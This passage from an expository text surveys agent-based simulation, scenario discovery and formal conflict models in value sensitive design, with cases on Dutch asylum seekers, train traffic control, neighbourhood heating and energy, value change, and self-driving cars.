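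In one school every pupil loses some independence, and in the other only one pupil does. But a survey would find almost no difference between these two groups of parents, and interviewing them one by one wouldn't reveal the difference in outcomes, however good the questions were.

Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, give a similar reason for using agent-based models to study values. Individual choices add up to social patterns, which in turn affect individuals through their values. They overstate the case when they call agent-based simulation the only technique that formally captures this two-way influence, since anyone can work out the parents' behaviour on paper. But doing so soon becomes impractical if the parents also have different friends, change their minds and hear about the insurer's discount.

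Simulation also avoids testing unfinished technology on people it might harm. Schicktanz and colleagues mention COACH, a system that prompts older adults with dementia to wash their hands. In some cases it only made them frightened or angry. People with dementia may also be unable to tell a designer what they think of a prototype, which limits what designers can learn from interviews.

### A model of the Dutch asylum system

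The most detailed agent-based model in value sensitive design concerns asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where applications rose to almost 59,000 in 2015. In later years, some people waited for months in reception centres with limited facilities. In *A Value Sensitive ABM of the Refugee Crisis in the Netherlands*, Gore, Wozny and colleagues (2019) simulated how the decisions of the organisations involved affect the newcomers' wellbeing and public opinion of how the system is run.

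The team began by interviewing 14 refugees who had received asylum, mostly men and mostly from Syria. It also interviewed an asylum lawyer, civil servants, and staff from the housing agency and several charities. Representatives of the organisations then took part in a "group decision room", where people discuss a question anonymously by computer. They ranked careful conduct by the Dutch government second among the values at stake, and respect for newcomers as human beings fourth. Health dropped off the list at one point, but the group put it back after a discussion. Safety and privacy also came up.

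The team then built the model around Schwartz's theory of basic values, which was established and easy to turn into code. For simplicity, the model used his four groups of values instead of all ten. Health became a separate variable, but privacy did not. The team suggested that better soundproofing might improve privacy, but the model would show no loss of privacy if the housing agency put two families in one room.

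There are four types of agent: newcomers, the housing agency, the immigration service (which decides asylum claims) and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Each has some compulsory tasks, apart from the NGOs, and some acts it can choose. Gore and colleagues link each optional act to a group of values:

| Value group | Newcomer | Housing agency | Immigration service | NGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
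| Conservation | Language class | House people with weak documents in worse buildings | Demand better documents | Raise funds |
| Self-enhancement | Work, study or, rarely, crime | Repair buildings | Discourage people from coming | Run a marketing campaign |
| Openness to change | Football | Adjust staffing | Accept weaker documents | Create activities for newcomers |
| Self-transcendence | Volunteer | Give out travel vouchers | Adjust staffing | Reschedule activities to suit newcomers |

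The agents' actions have side effects. Worse buildings damage newcomers' health, and someone in poor health can't join most activities. Public opinion rises when newcomers volunteer and falls when they commit crimes. It also falls when the immigration service rejects someone with adequate documents or accepts someone without them.

### Values as batteries

The team compares each group of values to a battery that slowly drains. Every agent has four, and each has a threshold from 0 to 100 that represents how much the agent cares about those values. An agent is satisfied if the battery's level is at or above the threshold. Acting on a value recharges its battery, but by less if the agent cares about it more:

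gain from one act = 100 − threshold

A threshold of 80 therefore gives a gain of 20, and an agent with this threshold has to act often to stay satisfied. At each step the agent finds the battery that is furthest below its threshold and chooses the act that will bring it closest to that threshold. A newcomer's wellbeing depends on all four shortfalls:

wellbeing = 100 − average shortfall

Take Hana, an invented newcomer who has a residence permit and lives in a city with an NGO. She starts like this:

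| Value group | Threshold | Level | Shortfall | Gain from one act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Openness to change | 20 | 35 | 0 | 80 |
| Self-enhancement | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Self-transcendence | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Her shortfalls average 15, so her wellbeing is 85. Suppose that every battery loses 5 points overnight and that all the activities are available every day. Her next three days would go as follows:

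| Day | Largest shortfall | What Hana does | Wellbeing the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-transcendence (30) | Volunteers | 90 |
| 2 | Conservation (25) | Goes to a language class | 92.5 |
| 3 | Self-enhancement (20) | Works or studies | 95 |

In the full model, Hana's progress would be less smooth because the housing agency offers each activity only on certain days. If she had to see a doctor, she would miss that day's activity.

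Under the rule for gains, an agent with a threshold of 100 gains nothing from any act, so the agents that care most about a value can never satisfy it. The team reasonably wanted important values to require more effort, but real people don't always need more of what matters most to them. Someone whose faith matters more to her than anything else may be content with one service a week.

The formula for wellbeing is also ambiguous about how to measure a shortfall. Hana scores 85 if her shortfalls are measured in points, but 75 if they are measured as shares of her thresholds (25%, 0%, 25% and 50%). The newcomers' thresholds are random and average about 50, so if shortfalls were measured in points, their average wellbeing could hardly fall below 50 even if every battery were empty. But the team reports runs with a wellbeing of about 20%, so the program probably uses shares or some other scale.

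### What the runs showed

The team ran the model with many settings, each for 1,000 simulated days, to find which conditions led to good and bad outcomes. Newcomers' wellbeing was low, at about 20%, if the cities had no NGO or if the NGO's activities didn't appeal to newcomers. The team's example is cycling lessons for people who think cycling is for children. To avoid this outcome, the NGO had to offer activities that people would join, but it didn't need to know which of their values were unmet.

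For wellbeing to reach about 80%, the NGO had to understand those unmet values as well, and public opinion had to be very favourable from the start. The housing agency, the immigration service and the NGO also had to prioritise self-transcendence and openness to change over self-enhancement and conservation.

Some of this follows almost directly from the model's rules. A reader could tell from them that NGOs matter without simulating 1,000 days. Newcomers can recharge self-transcendence only by volunteering or by joining an activity the NGO has created for that purpose, and both require an NGO. Language classes are open only to people with a residence permit, so people without one also need an NGO to recharge conservation. If Hana were still waiting for her permit in a city without an NGO, her batteries for both values would eventually run down, and her wellbeing could never exceed 65 points,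 however much football she played.

The importance of public opinion is harder to see in advance. Favourable public opinion brings NGOs donations, which they spend on activities that improve newcomers' wellbeing. Newcomers in a city with an NGO can also volunteer, which improves public opinion again. In a city where public opinion is poor at the start, this loop may never begin. Interviewing any one of the organisations would probably reveal only part of it.

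Gore and colleagues also found that the immigration service needed different values to maximise newcomers' wellbeing than to maximise public opinion, so the best policy for one came at the expense of the other. This conflict is the model's most useful result for a designer, because no single rule in the model sets newcomers against the public. However, the team had chosen to measure both outcomes before the first run.

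This result may not hold outside the simulation. The researchers and the experts they consulted judged the simulated behaviour realistic, but a comparison with the wellbeing of actual asylum seekers would be stronger evidence.

### What the stakeholders objected to

The team put its results on a website where visitors could choose actions for each organisation from menus and see two bars showing newcomers' wellbeing and public opinion. It then tested the site with people from the organisations involved, who found it unclear what "public opinion" meant and how the model calculated its percentages. They also wanted to see how other organisations' choices affected their own values, and which trade-offs each agent was making. The team replied that agents make millions of decisions in a single run, so showing them all would overwhelm everyone.

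The stakeholders also questioned the links between acts and values. Some thought that a language class serves self-enhancement rather than conservation, because it helps a person get ahead. Others asked whether one act could serve several groups of values.

How the model classifies language classes matters a great deal, because they are the only activity that recharges conservation without an NGO's help. If they counted as self-enhancement, Hana's class on the second day would not reduce her largest shortfall. In a city without an NGO, even newcomers with permits would have no way to recharge conservation. The estimated benefit of having an NGO would probably rise, even though nothing about real refugees or classes had changed.

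Gore and colleagues' article is inconsistent about which values motivate four of its agents' acts. In its table of acts, the immigration service accepts weaker documents out of openness to change and adjusts its staffing out of self-transcendence, while the NGO creates activities out of openness to change and schedules them out of self-transcendence. The text swaps the two values for both agents. When the team later described its runs, it followed the text for the NGO but the table for the immigration service.

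This could be more than a labelling mistake. The model treats openness and conservation as opposites, so an organisation's scores for the two always add up to 100. The same is true of self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Under the table's version, an immigration service that often tightens its standards for documents will seldom relax them. Under the text's version, it could score 80 on both conservation and self-transcendence, and would then keep tightening and relaxing the same standards. The advice to put self-transcendence and openness first holds under either version because it covers both groups, but a finding about only one of them might not.

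### Linking acts to values

Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, point out that nobody has developed a widely applicable method for getting from an abstract value to a particular act. Their model of a fishing village uses value trees. Each tree has one of Schwartz's values at the root, more concrete values on the branches and acts at the ends. For example, universalism might branch into care for the environment, and from there to buying an electric car.

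An act can appear on several trees. One villager goes fishing to be close to nature (universalism), another for adventure (stimulation), and another because the family always has (tradition). Heidari and colleagues therefore recharge only the value for which the agent chose the act. They can also give agents different parts of the same tree. Out of concern for the environment, one person may drive an electric car, while another takes the bus because they think making the batteries does more harm than petrol.

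This would let one newcomer in the refugee model take a language class to get ahead and another take it to fit in. But someone still has to draw the trees and decide how many people get each branch. A researcher could get this information from interviews by asking newcomers why they go to a class, much as interviewers ask "Why?" about a camera.

The fishing model uses a version of the battery, which Heidari and colleagues describe as a water tank. They add a multiplier so that a major act such as buying a house can count for more than buying an ice cream. Their agents also set priorities differently, by comparing each shortfall with the threshold:

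priority = 100 × (threshold − level) / threshold

On Hana's second day, her shortfall was 25 points for conservation and 15 for self-enhancement, so she went to her language class. Heidari's rule compares shortfalls as shares of her thresholds, which were about 31% and 37.5%, so under that rule she would have gone to work instead. Both rules seem plausible, and Schwartz's theory gives no reason to prefer either.

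They also relax the rule about opposites. With their preferred setting, the importance scores of two opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110, so an agent that gives universalism 70 can give power anything from 20 to 40. This allows some variety, but no villager can care deeply about both values. Schwartz found only that such pairs tend to clash, so some people may still hold both strongly. If a modeller builds the clash into every agent, the simulation can't be evidence for it.

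Heidari and colleagues accept that people don't always act on their values. They say goals and norms govern most small decisions, and values play an explicit role mainly in large ones, such as moving house or changing jobs. Their villagers face some large decisions, since they choose a job every month and may leave the village if they are homeless and unhappy. The refugee model, by contrast, uses values to explain why a newcomer plays football on a particular day, though the newcomer might just like football or have nothing else to do.

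### Train traffic controllers

Another case comes from ProRail, which manages Dutch train traffic from 13 regional centres and a national one. Each controller is responsible for one part of the network, so a breakdown can overwhelm one person while colleagues nearby have little to do. They rarely step in, partly because they don't always know how busy the others are and partly because controllers tend to ask for help late.

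Harbers and Neerincx, in *Value Sensitive Design of Automated Workload Distribution Support for Traffic Control Teams*, considered a possible remedy: a monitor that would measure each controller's mental load and emotional state, with software that would pass this information to others. They held a two-hour workshop with four ProRail employees, three IT experts and a research coordinator. The group listed two direct and nine indirect stakeholders, then the values of the main ones, then how the monitor would affect each value.

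The participants thought that the monitor would support most of the values but reduce the controllers' privacy, trust and power. They thought it could either help or harm team spirit and recognition. Harbers and Neerincx used these views to work out what each person should see. Controllers could see all their own data and switch the display off. Colleagues would learn only when to help someone and when to leave them alone, which doesn't require a constant feed of that person's emotions.

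Team leaders would probably want as much information as possible, which would disadvantage the controllers. Harbers and Neerincx found no easy answer to this conflict, but suggested a compromise, such as sharing data only during disruptions or only with the controller's consent.

Harbers later used simulation in a case study of a design trade-off in train traffic control. *Using agent-based simulations to address value tensions in design* (2018) concludes that the simulation helped to involve stakeholders and improved understanding of the trade-off.

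A simulation could estimate how much help controllers would lose if their team leader saw the data only during disruptions, which a designer can't learn from a workshop's list of values. With an agent-based model, the designer could try each policy on the same simulated breakdowns and measure how long controllers stay overloaded and how often someone else sees their data. If nearly all the leader's interventions came during disruptions, constant monitoring would reduce the controllers' privacy while giving them very little extra help.

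But the designer would know to count those disclosures only because people at the workshop had mentioned privacy. None of the four was a traffic controller, and they recommended repeating the exercise with controllers and team leaders. Understanding a trade-off better is also a modest benefit. A stronger test would compare the designs of teams that used the simulation with those of teams given only the list.

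### What goes in and what comes out

Schicktanz and colleagues propose simulating a "smart bracelet" that would detect when a care home resident with dementia is lost, give directions, and call a caregiver if the resident is still lost. Before running the simulation, the researchers must choose the values, decide which events affect each value, and set how many points each event adds or takes away. They want to use the simulation to work out what follows from these choices and whether the choices are consistent, and they don't claim that it would predict the bracelet's real effects.

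Suppose that in the simulation runs the bracelet calls a caregiver 12 times a week under one design and four times under another. Designers might not have guessed these numbers, but the runs can't show whether a call violates the resident's autonomy. Schicktanz and colleagues identified one group of people with dementia who wanted directions from a device but didn't want it to inform anybody else, and another group who accepted alarms and tracking, partly to relieve their caregivers. All 12 calls would violate the autonomy of a resident in the first group, but possibly none would for a resident in the second.

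Writing such choices down as numbers at least makes them easier to challenge. A programmer has to decide whether a call lowers autonomy by one point or five, whereas a designer can say "autonomy matters" in a meeting without being asked what it means. Melnyk and colleagues urge modellers to state their assumptions openly so that others can challenge them. The eight models they introduce rely heavily on assumptions, since only four used data about people's values, three from a large European survey and one from interviews.

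A team can check how much a result depends on a disputed link by changing the link and running the model again. In the refugee model, the team could link language classes to self-enhancement instead and see whether newcomers' wellbeing still conflicts with public opinion. If it does, the stakeholders can take the conflict seriously even if they disagree about the classes.

People who look at a model can add values to its list, as they can with a crude mock-up, but rerunning the model won't add any. When stakeholders said that a language class is about getting ahead, they told the team something about newcomers' lives that wasn't in the model's code.

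## Searching many simulation runs for value conflicts

Changing one disputed setting at a time can miss value tensions that appear only when several conditions occur together, and even a small model has too many combinations of inputs to try by hand. Scenario discovery automates the search through them. Researchers run a model many times with different inputs, mark the runs that end in an outcome of interest, and look for simple ranges of inputs that contain most of those runs.

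*Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents scenario discovery as a tool for finding future conditions in which a policy would fail, so that decision makers can hedge against them. Tristan de Wildt and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have used it to look for value conflicts, here meaning value tensions that a model detects by an explicit test, such as one value rising while another falls.

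### Coverage and density

Suppose the makers of TrayCheck, the invented canteen system, have a simulation of how alerts to parents spread through a school. They don't know how many parents will switch on the alerts without encouragement, or how large a discount the insurer will offer for children's records. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different combinations of these and other inputs, and mark a conflict whenever parents' reassurance rises while pupils' independence falls.

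They find the conflict in 200 runs. They also notice that 180 runs combine a discount above £50 with at least 5% of parents who need no encouragement, and that 150 of these 180 show the conflict. Two measures describe how good this range is:

coverage = conflicts inside the range / all conflicts = 150 / 200 = 0.75

density = conflicts inside the range / all runs inside the range = 150 / 180 ≈ 0.83

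The density in this range is far above the 0.20 for all runs, so the range is informative. But 50 of the other 820 runs, about 6%, also had conflicts, so the team shouldn't treat conditions outside the range as safe.

The usual algorithm for finding such ranges is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. As Arzamasov explains in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (2019), PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries trimming a small share of the runs from either end of each input's range, then makes the cut that leaves the highest density of conflicts. If the 50 TrayCheck runs with the smallest discounts include only one conflict, cutting them leaves 199 conflicts in 950 runs and raises the density from 0.20 to 0.21. PRIM repeats this many times, and the user then chooses one of the resulting boxes.

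The choice usually involves a trade-off between density and coverage. A tighter box might hold 100 TrayCheck runs, 98 of them with the conflict, for a density of 0.98 but a coverage of only 0.49. *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) adds interpretability, measured by how many inputs the box restricts. In an example from EMA Workbench's software guide, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 1 and its coverage is 0.51. However, it restricts six inputs at once, which is more than most policymakers could keep in mind.

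Density is not the probability of a conflict in real life. Researchers typically draw the inputs evenly from their ranges because the likelihood of each input value is unknown or disputed. If insurers hardly ever offer discounts above £50, the TrayCheck conflict could be rare even though such discounts usually lead to it in the model.

PRIM also needs many runs. If a slice contains only 10 runs and the true rate of conflict there is 20%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, so the algorithm can easily trim the wrong slice. Arzamasov trains a second, faster model to imitate the simulation, uses it to label many new combinations of inputs, and applies PRIM to those. This reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average, but the ranges PRIM finds then depend on how well the second model imitates the simulation.

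An alternative algorithm, CART, divides all the runs into separate regions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. This preference isn't firmly established, since *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* describes earlier comparisons as ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

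### Conflicts in local energy supply

De Wildt, Chappin and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicted by decarbonisation*, used PRIM to find which kinds of neighbourhood conflicts would arise in if households could produce their own energy. Instead of values, they modelled capabilities, which are the real opportunities on Nussbaum's list.

The model has 961 households, which differ in resources (such as income), education and how suitable their homes are for producing energy. They belong to production groups of anything from one household to all 961. At each step, a household can stay in its group, join a neighbour's or produce alone. It picks the feasible option with the highest total score on five capabilities:

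| Capability | When a household scores highly |
|---|---|
| Emotions | Its resources and education are well above the minimum its group requires, so it needn't worry about energy |
| Control | Its group is small |
| Thought | Its group is fairly small and its members' homes differ, so there is more to learn |
| Trust | Its neighbours belong to groups of a similar size |
| Affiliation | Its neighbours have similar levels of the other capabilities |

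The researchers ran the model 2,000 times, varying nine inputs such as average income and how closely rich households cluster together, and applied PRIM to each pair of capabilities. Trust and Thought, for example, conflicted mostly where average education was between 4.1 and 10 on a ten-point scale, the average suitability of homes was between 4.7 and 10, and richer households tended to have more suitable homes. The box PRIM found for this pair also restricted clustering by income, but only to between 0.035 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so clustering hardly mattered. With its five restrictions combined, the box covers about a fifth of the possible inputs.

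De Wildt and colleagues sorted the conflicts into five classes:

| Class | Neighbourhood | What households choose | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low to medium income | Large groups | Everyone gives up control and learning for affordable energy |
| 2 | Rich and educated, but with unsuitable homes | Large groups | Richer households, which would have liked more control |
| 3 | Mostly rich and educated | Medium-sized groups | Poorer households, which pay more to keep up with their neighbours |
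| 4 | Educated, with suitable homes mainly among the rich | The rich produce alone | Everyone loses trust |
| 5 | Very rich and educated, with suitable homes | Small groups, and the richest produce alone | The others lose control and learning because the richest don't join them |

They consider the third class particularly serious. The losers may go unnoticed because they are few or poorly represented by political parties, and compensating them would take a lot of resources. A survey of the whole neighbourhood could easily miss them too.

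Some of these conflicts follow closely from how the values are defined. Trust measures only whether neighbours make similar choices, so it must fall when the rich produce alone and everyone else stays in a group. In reality, people can trust neighbours who have different solar panels. The formulas also implicitly give some values more weight than others. As published, the formula for Control gives about 2 points out of 10 to a household in the largest possible group and 4 to one that produces alone. Emotions starts at 0 and can rise towards 10, so it can influence a household's choice much more.

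De Wildt and colleagues varied the formulas' parameters and found that their conclusions about the five classes didn't change. The conclusions therefore don't seem to depend on the exact numbers, but they could still depend on the definitions, which stayed the same. The researchers describe the runs as "what if" analyses, not predictions of behaviour, and accept that many other definitions would be valid. The model is mainly useful for connecting each conflict to a kind of neighbourhood, which the definitions alone don't do.

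### Heating a neighbourhood in The Hague

De Wildt, Boijmans and colleagues (2021), in *An ex ante assessment of value conflicts and social acceptance*, adapted the model to a real neighbourhood, the Vruchtenbuurt in The Hague. Most of its houses use natural gas and have poor insulation or none. In 2015 a group of residents began looking for a more sustainable system, and the researchers wanted to know which options would cause value conflicts.

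They compiled a list of values from five articles on energy and discussed it with experts, who chose the values that mattered for this neighbourhood. Of the 13 people they interviewed, most worked for ministries, public agencies or energy organisations, and two were local people active in the project. In a second round, the researchers asked whether any important values were missing. They ended up with five:

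- thermal comfort (enough heat for wellbeing)
- affordability (heating and equipment take a reasonable share of income)
- environmental sustainability (limited impact on the ecosystem)
- autonomy (the household chooses how much heat it uses)
- inclusiveness (the household can take part in shared activities)

The researchers preferred experts because households might know little about the systems and notice the risks only once they faced them. They accepted that experts might not know how varied the households were. A value that no expert mentioned, such as quiet for people living near heat pumps, would be missing from every simulation run.

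The team tested seven variants of three types of system:

| Type | Variants |
|---|---|
| District heating at 70 °C | Waste heat from industry; geothermal heat with shared heat pumps |
| District heating at 40 °C | Geothermal heat with a heat pump in each home; geothermal heat with electric boilers |
| All-electric | Heat pumps; electric boilers; both |

It tried each variant with no financial support, with zero-interest loans and with subsidies, which makes 21 combinations.

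In the model, each household chooses between gas and the new system to satisfy its values, and its choice can affect its neighbours. The run stops when no household can gain further. The program then checks whether each value has risen or fallen for each household. If a household becomes more sustainable but its poorly insulated house gets colder, sustainability conflicts with comfort. Values can also conflict between households. If most of a street switches and one family can't afford to, the others gain sustainability while that family loses inclusiveness.

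De Wildt and colleagues report how often each pair of values conflicted, rather than coverage or density. A score of 0.7 means the conflict appeared in 70% of the runs for that combination. The runs differed because households acted in a random order and the researchers had to assign some household characteristics at random. The score therefore shows how much a conflict depends on these random differences, not how likely it is to occur in The Hague.

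They sorted the conflicts into eight groups:

| What conflicts | Systems | Households that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability and autonomy with comfort | District heating with geothermal heat and heat pumps | Low and middle incomes, poor insulation, flats and duplexes |
| The same, and no household gains comfort | All-electric with heat pumps | High incomes, single-family houses |
| Sustainability and autonomy with affordability | District heating, except with electric boilers | Low and middle incomes, low heat use, people living alone |
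| The same, and no household saves money | 40 °C with electric boilers; all-electric | Middle and high incomes, single-family houses |
| Comfort with affordability | 70 °C with geothermal heat; 40 °C | Low incomes, low heat use |
| The same, and no household saves money | All-electric with heat pumps and boilers | Middle and high incomes, low to medium heat use |
| Sustainability with inclusiveness | District heating | Low and middle incomes, tenants, flats and duplexes |
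| Sustainability with inclusiveness | All-electric | Middle to high incomes |

Poorer households are missing from the all-electric rows because few of them can afford to switch, not because these systems suit them. A designer who counted only the losers could conclude that the most expensive systems are the fairest.

The researchers assess each type of system separately and don't choose a best type overall. For district heating at 70 °C, they prefer waste heat as the source because it reduces comfort the least. That variant still has two conflicts, over affordability and inclusiveness, and the researchers suggest directing financial support to low-income families in poorly insulated homes. They consider the conflict over inclusiveness less severe because the households that lose affordability are richer. This reasoning is unconvincing because, in their own results, poorer households and tenants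 lose inclusiveness.

### Why the researchers don't claim to predict behaviour

De Wildt and colleagues let the households in their model pursue their values only to reveal where those values conflict. They say in a footnote that they don't claim real households behave this way, because real decisions depend on attitudes, partial information and social networks, which nobody can forecast for the decades that a heating system lasts. They also acknowledge that people may reject a system that creates no value conflict, or accept one despite a conflict.

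This is a reasonable defence for conflicts within a single household. A heat pump will leave a draughty house colder whatever made the owner buy it. The defence works less well for conflicts between households, because these depend on who switches. If people actually switch when a friend recommends it, the families left out may live on different streets from the families left out in the model.

The map of losers also depends on how the researchers filled in missing data. They had no incomes for individual households, so they assigned the highest incomes to single-family houses, lower ones to duplexes and the lowest to flats, with some random variation. They later attribute the conflicts over inclusiveness to how income and housing type cluster in the neighbourhood. The housing types are real, but the clustering of income is partly their own assumption. Before acting on the map, the city could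 check it against confidential income records or ask residents. *Anticipating social acceptance of heating alternatives in Amsterdam* (Van Liefland, 2021), a master's thesis that de Wildt helped supervise, applies a similar approach to another city.

### When priorities change after a system is built

People may live with a value conflict for years before anyone objects. In *Value conflicts in energy systems*, De Wildt (2020) argues that building a system means putting some values ahead of others, and that acceptance can collapse later if society comes to rank those values differently. Value change is a shift over time in which values a society holds or how it ranks them, and it can include a change in what a value means. For example, "safe" cigarettes, with better filters and less nicotine, led some people to redefine health as smoking those instead of not smoking.

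Researchers in the heating study brainstormed events that might turn each conflict into a problem. Residents who accepted higher bills for sustainability might change their minds in a recession. After an unusually cold winter, people with chilly homes might complain to the authorities or buy electric heaters, which could overload the grid. House prices might not reflect what owners had spent on insulation.

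These scenarios give planners something to prepare for, but they come from the authors' experience, not the simulation. No run tests whether a cold winter would change anyone's priorities. Some of the events also aren't really changes in values. A family whose new heating turns out worse than expected may care about comfort as much as before. The distinction matters for design because better information beforehand could prevent the family's disappointment but wouldn't stop a recession from changing people's priorities.

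### A simulation of value change

De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, simulate how a society's values change. They start from van de Poel and Olya Kudina's theory that values are tools for recognising and solving moral problems. In this theory, a society may change its values when they can't deal with a new problem.

In the model, a society meets its needs with technologies that can cause moral problems. If the society already has a relevant value, it recognises a problem early. Otherwise it notices only when the problem becomes severe, and a new value can then emerge. The society can respond by making a value more important, either temporarily or permanently, or by inventing a technology that fits its values. Values that it doesn't need for some time fade away.

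One example is a society that values safety and reliability and burns coal. It overlooks the environmental damage until the damage is severe, and then sustainability emerges as a value. Coal becomes less acceptable, and the society may turn to wind turbines, which bring complaints about their noise and their effect on the landscape.

De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings for six inputs, including how open the society is to change and how long it remembers unused values. They wanted to see whether it would reproduce four phenomena:

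- **Stable values.** Societies that forgot their values quickly had more severe moral problems, because they mostly noticed a problem only once it was serious.
- **Differences in openness to change.** The worst outcomes occurred mostly when needs changed sharply and openness was between 0 and 31 on a scale of 100. More open societies had fewer recognised problems at any time, but they also created more new ones.
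- **Moral revolutions**, meaning large changes in the importance of values over a short period. These were more common after bigger shocks, and tended to occur when a society had many moral problems and few values, often only two.
- **Lock-in**, meaning that a society keeps using a technology it finds morally unacceptable. This occurred, but not in the way the authors expected.

They had predicted that lock-in would result from value change combined with little innovation, but two of the three patterns they found involved a lot of innovation. In the third, societies with little innovation changed their values only temporarily, so they escaped lock-in briefly and then fell back into it. The model also couldn't produce the best-known kind of lock-in, in which people stick with a technology although a better one is available, because its agents always prefer an acceptable technology if there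 is one.

### What reproducing a phenomenon shows

De Wildt and van de Poel show that their rules are enough to produce something like a moral revolution, but not that real ones happen this way. Similarly, a model of a garden sprinkler can reproduce a wet lawn, but so can a model of rain, so neither shows what wetted a particular lawn. De Wildt and van de Poel didn't compare their results with real-world data or with a model of a rival theory. They also say that they often can't tell whether a result comes from the theory or from other choices they made to build the model.

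Some of the successes were also easy to achieve. If values help a society recognise problems early, a society that keeps forgetting its values will obviously recognise problems late. The authors added the stability of values to their list only after noticing that values could disappear in the model, which seemed undesirable to them. They dropped two other phenomena, moral progress and the coexistence of different values, because these would have needed a different model. The four phenomena are therefore not an independent test of the theory.

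The failed prediction about lock-in is more informative, because it shows that the simulation could produce results that contradicted the researchers' expectations. Building the model also forced them to state the theory more precisely. A stronger test would use the history of one technology, such as coal, to check whether this model predicts the timing of the rise of sustainability more accurately than a rival model.

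The bigger limitation for a designer is that the model doesn't specify what its values are. A run can show that a new value emerges after a shock, but not whether that value is privacy, sustainability or something nobody has named yet.

### Cross-impact balances

A simpler method works with named values and needs no programming. De Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, use cross-impact balances, which turn expert judgements about what influences what into a set of consistent scenarios. The method has three steps:

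1. List the factors that matter and the possible states of each, such as low or high importance for privacy.
2. Score how strongly each state of one factor directly promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to 3.
3. Check every combination of states, and keep those in which the states support one another.

In this example of the third step, which uses invented scores, a scenario combines strict enforcement of privacy law, poor privacy design and high importance for privacy. Strict enforcement scores 2 for low importance, because people have less to worry about, and −2 for high importance. Poor design scores −1 for low importance and 1 for high importance. The totals are 1 for low importance and −1 for high importance. The scenario assumes high importance although low importance has the higher total, so it is inconsistent and the method rejects it.

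De Wildt and Schweizer applied the method to voice assistants such as Alexa, drawing on one expert and the research literature. They considered privacy and "sociality" (how responsible owners feel for telling visitors that a device may be listening). Only 12 of 5,184 combinations were consistent. In six of them, governments enforced privacy law at least moderately and both values had low importance. In the other six, enforcement was weak and both values had high importance. Manufacturers who expect weak enforcement therefore have a specific reason to add a way of alerting visitors.

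Their other case was gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population and could reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The values they examined were public health and ecological stability. They report 36 consistent scenarios out of 3,888 combinations, although the states they list allow only 1,728. None of the 36 had both values at low importance, so they expect gene drives to remain contested.

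A scenario can be consistent without being likely. In some of the gene drive scenarios, the mosquito population shrinks although nothing else in the scenario makes it shrink. The results also depend heavily on a few people's scores. Because they describe society as a whole, they can't show a minority that cares much more about privacy than everyone else.

People can take part without agreeing on exactly how to define each value. Two people might disagree about whether an owner should only mention the device or also offer to change its settings, but still agree that worse privacy makes the owner's responsibility more important. The discussion may bring up a factor the team left out, which the team then has to add to the list and score. De Wildt and Schweizer acknowledge that the calculation can't produce a value that wasn't on the original list.

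## Formal models of goals, beliefs and rules

Cross-impact balances test whether a set of assumptions about society is consistent. Researchers in logic and game theory similarly check whether any course of action can meet everyone's goals, or obey all of a system's rules, at once. Much of this work concerns self-driving cars and care robots, which may have to act when nobody is there to interpret a value for them.

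### When two agents are in conflict

Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, define conflict between two agents, such as two cars. If both agents have complete information, they are in conflict when three things are true:

1. A can achieve all its goals if B does what A asks.
2. B can achieve all its goals if A does what B asks.
3. No combination of actions achieves all the goals of both.

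Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, give the example of two cars that reach a narrowing road at the same time. Each wants to proceed and to avoid a collision:

| | B drives on | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | They collide | A achieves both goals; B is safe but loses time |
| **A waits** | B achieves both goals; A is safe but loses time | Both are safe but lose time |

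Each car can get everything it wants if the other waits, but no cell of the table gives both cars everything.

Rakow and colleagues summarise the definition from one agent's point of view. The agent is in conflict if, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly serves its goals best. Car A should drive on if B waits and wait if B drives on, so it has no clearly best choice until it knows what B will do. This summary is looser than Damm's original definition. A driver choosing between two equally empty lanes also has no clearly best strategy, but Damm wouldn't count that as a conflict because nobody has to give anything up.

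Whether the goals conflict also depends on their wording. If "proceed" means getting through within a minute rather than immediately, both cars can meet their goals by taking turns.

An agent can also be wrong about whether it is in a conflict. If A expects B to drive on but B is about to park, the conflict is believed but not actual, because both cars can achieve their goals. If a van hides B from A's sensors, A is in an actual conflict but doesn't believe it is.

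Damm and colleagues represent a car's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. A strategy is winning only if it achieves the car's goals in all of them. In one example, car A's goal is to pull out around an obstacle while car B approaches from behind in the next lane. A prefers to go after B if B is fast and before B if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar (a laser sensor) indicates that it is slow. No single plan suits both worlds. If B then reports that it is fast and A trusts the report, A can discard the worlds in which B is slow, which resolves the conflict without either car giving up a goal.

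Damm and colleagues propose that cars resolve conflicts in four steps, each requiring more cooperation and leaving less privacy than the one before. The cars share their observations, then their plans, then their goals, and only then negotiate which goals to sacrifice. For the last step, the program needs a weight for each combination of goals. In their example, avoiding a collision comes first, and car B's goal of going fast outweighs car A's goal of changing lanes because B is already in the fast lane. They say the weights must reflect ethics and law, but their model doesn't supply the weights.

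To check a plan, the program uses a logic solver to search for a sequence of events in which the plan fails. If there is none, the plan always works within the model. This is an advantage over scenario discovery, which samples a limited number of runs and can miss a rare failure. But the researchers tried their method only on a toy example, in which two cars hop from position to position along a two-lane road.

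### A five-step procedure for drawing out values

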